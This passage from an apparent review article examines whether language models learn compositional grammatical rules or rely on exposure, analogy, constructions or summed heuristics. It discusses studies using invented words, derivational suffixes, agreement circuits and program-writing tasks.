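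Exposure to the test words can't be the whole benefit of pretraining either. In *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers*, Orhan (2021) found that pretraining only on other languages, or only on code, also improved results on SCAN and COGS, which are in English. The code control isn't perfect, because code usually contains some English. Pretraining on protein sequences mostly made results worse. Exposure also doesn't guarantee success, because the T5 result in ReCOGS that Jabbar and colleagues attribute to exposure doesn't carry over to COGS.

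### Invented words and invented languages

Wilson, Petty and Frank (2023), in *How Abstract Is Linguistic Generalization in Large Language Models?*, taught BERT and two related models the nouns "thax" and "gorx" using twelve sentences like "I sprayed the thax onto the door", changing only the new words' vectors. The models then had to choose between the two nouns in 78 sentence structures, including passives and questions such as "Which thax was the gorx sprayed with?" They chose correctly 81% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

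The vectors suggest a simpler explanation for this than a rule that applies to any noun. "Thax" had ended up close to words for substances people spray. The models could treat it as another word of that kind, and they had seen such words in many positions during pretraining.

To rule this out, Wilson and colleagues invented a verb, "blork", and arbitrarily chose six nouns as its subjects and another six as its objects. They trained the models on active sentences. Anyone who understands passives should expect the usual objects of "blork" to become the subjects of "was blorked". The models placed 76% to 89% of the nouns correctly in the active training sentences, but only 21% to 56% in passives where the object noun came first. They tended to keep each noun on the same side of the verb as in training.

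This is good evidence that these models had no passive rule that covered every verb, but weaker evidence about people or larger models. Wilson and colleagues argued from a thought experiment that people would succeed, and the models they tested were small by current standards. The models also had to learn preferences that no real verb has.

In a newer control, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, gave several models written descriptions of whole invented languages, with no example outputs. The models included GPT-4o, a base version of Llama, and Qwen with and without step-by-step thinking. The languages combined features that are rare or unknown in real ones, so familiar word sequences often led to the wrong answer. Each rule was clearly followed by at least one model, most models followed most of the rules, and some translations matched the answer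 key exactly.

Recalling familiar sequences can't explain the models' success, which was uneven. However, following a rule stated in a prompt is different from having learned a rule of English from examples. Zimmerman and colleagues don't try to identify the mechanism.

*Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to build a similar control for English. The method replaces the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in web text with others of the same grammatical form, and keeps words like "the" and "on". "The cat on the mat froze" might become "The treaty on the spoon sneezed". A model that depends on familiar word combinations should do much worse on such sentences. Their structures would still be familiar, though, so the method controls for exposure to words but not to structures.

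### Analogy with remembered words

A learner can also handle a new word by analogy with similar words it remembers. If "sing" becomes "sang", then "spling" might become "splang". Analogy and rules usually give the same answer for regular patterns, so a model's success on those patterns doesn't show which it uses.

In *Derivational morphology reveals analogical generalization in large language models*, Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025) therefore chose a pattern that is only partly regular. English turns adjectives into nouns with "-ity" or "-ness". Adjectives ending in "-able" nearly always take "-ity" ("availability") and those ending in "-ish" take "-ness" ("selfishness"), but those ending in "-ive" or "-ous" can take either.

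They fitted two older models of human learning to word pairs from the training text of GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter language model. The rule-based model extracts rules such as "add -ity after -tive" and applies the most reliable one that fits. The analogical model stores every example and gives more weight to those that sound most like the new word. Each model had one version that counted each distinct word once (types) and another that counted every occurrence (tokens).

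Hofmann and colleagues then invented 50 adjectives for each ending and compared the models' choices with GPT-J's. The table shows how often they agreed, in per cent:

| Ending | Rules, types | Rules, tokens | Analogy, types | Analogy, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -able | 89.3 | 89.3 | 89.3 | 89.3 |
| -ish | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| -ive | 65.8 | 66.2 | 62.2 | 68.8 |
| -ous | 65.7 | 61.3 | 61.0 | 70.3 |

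Rules and analogy can predict different nouns from the invented adjective "pepulative". The best rule for words in "-tive" gives "pepulativity", and "-ity" is also more common among similar words if each word counts once. But "manipulativeness" occurs 1,544 times in the training text and "manipulativity" only 26 times, so the token version of the analogical model predicts "pepulativeness", which GPT-J also preferred.

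Hofmann and colleagues also looked at real words for which only one of the two forms occurs in the training text. GPT-J was more confident of the correct form when that form was frequent, even for very regular endings like "-less". On many rule-based theories, speakers build regular forms as needed instead of storing them, so frequency shouldn't matter. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that GPT-J doesn't use rules for any of these endings.

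That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The best analogical model gets about three in ten of the variable cases wrong, and its lead over the token version of the rule-based model isn't statistically significant for "-ive". The frequency effect does show that GPT-J has memorised individual words. But a system could have a rule and also memorise the rule's most common results, which would make it more confident about frequent words. Memory would then matter most where the rule is least reliable, which is the pattern Hofmann and colleagues found.

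If GPT-J uses analogy, it does so differently from people. The version of the analogical model that counts types best predicted the choices of 22 English speakers. GPT-J agreed with the speakers' majority choice on 63% of the "-ive" words and 50% of the "-ous" words, while GPT-4 agreed on only 44% and 40%. Moisio and colleagues' results suggest that the variety of types may matter more to transformers in syntax.

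It is also unclear how analogy would work for phrases. "The cat on the mat froze" resembles "The cake on the table burned", but it also contains the words "the mat froze". A learner that treats "the mat" as the subject of "froze" makes an attraction error. To use the resemblance to the cake sentence instead, it has to match "the cat on the mat" with "the cake on the table", which requires either a way of grouping words or a flat pattern of word classes. An analogical account of nested phrases would therefore have to include much of the rule-based account it was supposed to replace.

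### Are rules the wrong standard?

Weissweiler, Mahowald and Goldberg (2025), in *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules*, dispute that people's own generalisations are rules. They describe a language as a network of constructions, which are learned pairings of form and function. Constructions range from single words to abstract sentence patterns, and many have slots that accept some fillers more easily than others.

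One of their examples is "X is the new Y". People readily produce new instances, such as "Semiconductor chips are the new oil". But "Orange is the new oil" and "103 is the new 101" make little sense, even though 103 and 101 are both numbers. A rule with two variables would allow all three sentences.

Even simple modification has exceptions. Under the set-based rule for "the cat on the mat", green tea would be anything that is both green and tea, but green tea is closer to yellow. Learners score well on SCAN by applying "twice" to every new verb, although "think twice" means to hesitate. On this view, a model that applied every rule uniformly would be less like a person, and some failures on COGS and SCAN may be weak evidence about its English. Most researchers in the field seem to use a different standard, since 87% of the 79 researchers in a 2024 survey cited by Weissweiler and colleagues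 thought that language models weren't compositional enough.

A model may also learn a construction without direct examples of it. Weissweiler and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Kanishka Misra and Kyle Mahowald, who removed every instance of a rare construction from a model's training data. The model still learned something about the construction, because related ones remained in the data. This resembles the effect of type diversity on prepositional phrases.

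The objection is convincing for idioms and for verbs with their own preferences, but much less convincing for the object-to-subject PP test. English speakers easily understand "The cat on the mat froze", and neither a special meaning nor missing context explains why a model would interpret it as saying that the mat froze. Weissweiler and colleagues allow rule-like constructions as a limiting case, and attaching a prepositional phrase to a noun phrase is a good candidate for one.

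Construction grammarians also say that a unit made of several constructions can fill a slot in another construction. They therefore accept nesting, and disagree with rule theorists mainly about modularity. A rule should work equally well for any noun phrase, while a construction can work better with frequent or typical fillers. Evidence that accuracy varies with the words in a slot would favour constructions over strict rules, but it wouldn't count against hierarchy.

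### Adding up weak heuristics

Many researchers who study the internal workings of language models think that the models combine a large number of heuristics in parallel. Each heuristic gives every possible next word a score, called a logit, and the model adds the scores. Turning logits into probabilities involves an exponential function, so adding two heuristics' logits $z_1$ and $z_2$ amounts to multiplying their probabilities and rescaling:

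$$p(w) = \frac{e^{z_1(w) + z_2(w)}}{\sum_u e^{z_1(u) + z_2(u)}} \propto p_1(w)\,p_2(w)$$

Suppose a model has to continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" or "is". One heuristic favours agreement with the first noun, and a weaker one favours agreement with the nearest noun:

| | are | is |
|---|---|---|
| Agree with the first noun ("keys") | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Agree with the nearest noun ("cabinet") | 0.30 | 0.70 |
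| Product | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| Rescaled to add up to 1 | 0.79 | 0.21 |

The model gives the correct verb a higher probability without building a phrase. If "cabinets" replaces "cabinet", the second heuristic's probabilities swap and the probability of "are" rises to 0.95. Two crude heuristics are therefore enough to produce both correct agreement and a tendency towards attraction errors.

Composing rules is a different operation:

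```
adding    first_noun(sentence) + nearest_noun(sentence)
nesting   froze(the_cat(on(the_mat)))
```

A model that combines heuristics by adding them applies each one to the sentence separately, so their order doesn't matter, whereas a model that nests rules applies each rule to the result of the one inside it.

A sum of heuristics can work even if each part is unreliable, unlike a flat solution, which is an exact procedure. For example, some small networks trained to add numbers and give the remainder after division by a prime contain several independent circuits, each of which gets about a third of the inputs wrong on its own. The sum of their outputs is nearly always right, because the circuits all tend to support the correct answer, while their errors fall on different wrong answers.

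Heuristics can also be specific to a context, such as French text. At the extreme, each heuristic covers a single remembered phrase, which is memorisation. A model can therefore be anywhere between memorising sentences and having a few general rules, and constructions would be somewhere in the middle.

The design of transformers makes this account plausible, since every layer adds its results to the same vectors. But later layers also use the results of earlier ones, so a transformer can do more than add up independent votes. In pythia-1b's agreement circuit, the effects of the last neurons add up, but those neurons depend on information about the subject that earlier neurons compute.

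Defenders of rules can also cite *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar, 2022), which studied a heuristic based on how many words two texts share, in tasks such as recognising paraphrases. Larger models relied on this heuristic much less, and longer training also led models to abandon it. However, the models could have replaced it with better heuristics instead of a rule.

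### Asking models to state the rules

In *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*, Xu, Wang and Wang (2026) show a model a complete dataset and ask it to write a program that produces the data. This avoids the problem of exposure because they don't withhold any combinations.

Each input is a string of four letters and each output is a grid of 16 cells. Every letter has two possible values and controls four cells of its own, so there are 16 examples. A program that treats the letters separately needs eight table entries, each linking one letter to four cells, for a total size of 8 × 5 = 40. A program that simply lists the examples has 16 entries, each linking four letters to 16 cells, for a size of 16 × 20 = 320. If $L$ is the size of a program's table plus 20 for every wrong output, the score is:

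$$C = 100 \times \frac{320 - L}{320 - 40}$$

Results below 0 count as 0. A program of size 40 with two wrong outputs scores about 86. A program that lists all the examples scores 0, even though every output is right.

The models' average scores depended strongly on which cells each letter controlled:

| Each letter controls | o3-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
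| One row, in order | 95.7 | 92.9 | 89.8 | 0.0 |
| One row, in shuffled order | 73.2 | 76.6 | 26.5 | 0.0 |
| One column | 27.3 | 30.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Four random cells | 0.7 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

All four versions have the same compositional structure, so the low scores suggest that these models found rules mainly where the layout made them easy to see. Programming wasn't the obstacle, since the four models that Xu and colleagues checked wrote correct programs at least 98% of the time when the rules for the random version were explained in words. The models in the table date from 2024 and 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about current models.

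The comparison with ordinary answers is more relevant to mechanism. DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning was given eight of the 16 examples and had to predict outputs for new strings. When each letter controlled a two-by-two block of cells, it got 86.7% right, but its programs scored only 1.9. Across models, accuracy on new strings and program scores weren't significantly correlated.

A model can therefore generalise without being able to state the rule. It may still have the rule, just as most people know the grammar of their own language but can't state it. A model that states the right rule may also produce its answers in another way.

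### What each account predicts

Disabling parts of a model can help distinguish between these accounts in ways that accuracy scores can't. One small circuit in pythia-1b handles agreement across new words and constructions, which we wouldn't expect if the model relied only on memories of particular sentences. As a control, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues also disabled randomly chosen neurons, which did less damage than disabling the same number of neurons linked to either hierarchical or linear grammars. This counts against heuristics spread across so many neurons that no small group matters, but it doesn't rule out a few strong heuristics.

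Deeper nesting is the least explored area for large pretrained models, and LLaMA's results on SLOG were mixed.

In the table, "fits" and "conflicts" describe results from pretrained models, "mixed" means that some results fit the prediction and others conflict with it, and "untested" means that no experiment described here tests the prediction directly. A result that fits one account may also fit others.

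| Account | Rare or invented words | New positions | Deeper nesting | Disabling selected parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composed rules | Little loss once the model knows the word's class (mixed) | Similar accuracy everywhere (mixed) | Gradual decline (mixed) | Damages every use of one rule (mixed) |
| Exposure | Large loss (fits) | Success only in positions seen in pretraining (mixed) | Failure at depths rare in text (mixed) | Damages particular words or phrases (conflicts) |
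| Analogy | Depends on similar, frequent words (fits) | Depends on similar words in that position (fits) | Depends on similar deep examples (untested) | Losing similar examples changes the answer (untested) |
| Constructions | Depends on how well the word suits the slot (untested) | Varies with the construction's frequency (untested) | Works if phrases can fill slots, but less well for rare combinations (untested) | Damage spreads to related constructions (untested) |
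| Weak heuristics | Gradual loss as fewer heuristics apply (untested) | Errors where heuristics disagree (fits) | More errors as disagreements increase (untested) | Each small group of parts matters little (conflicts) |
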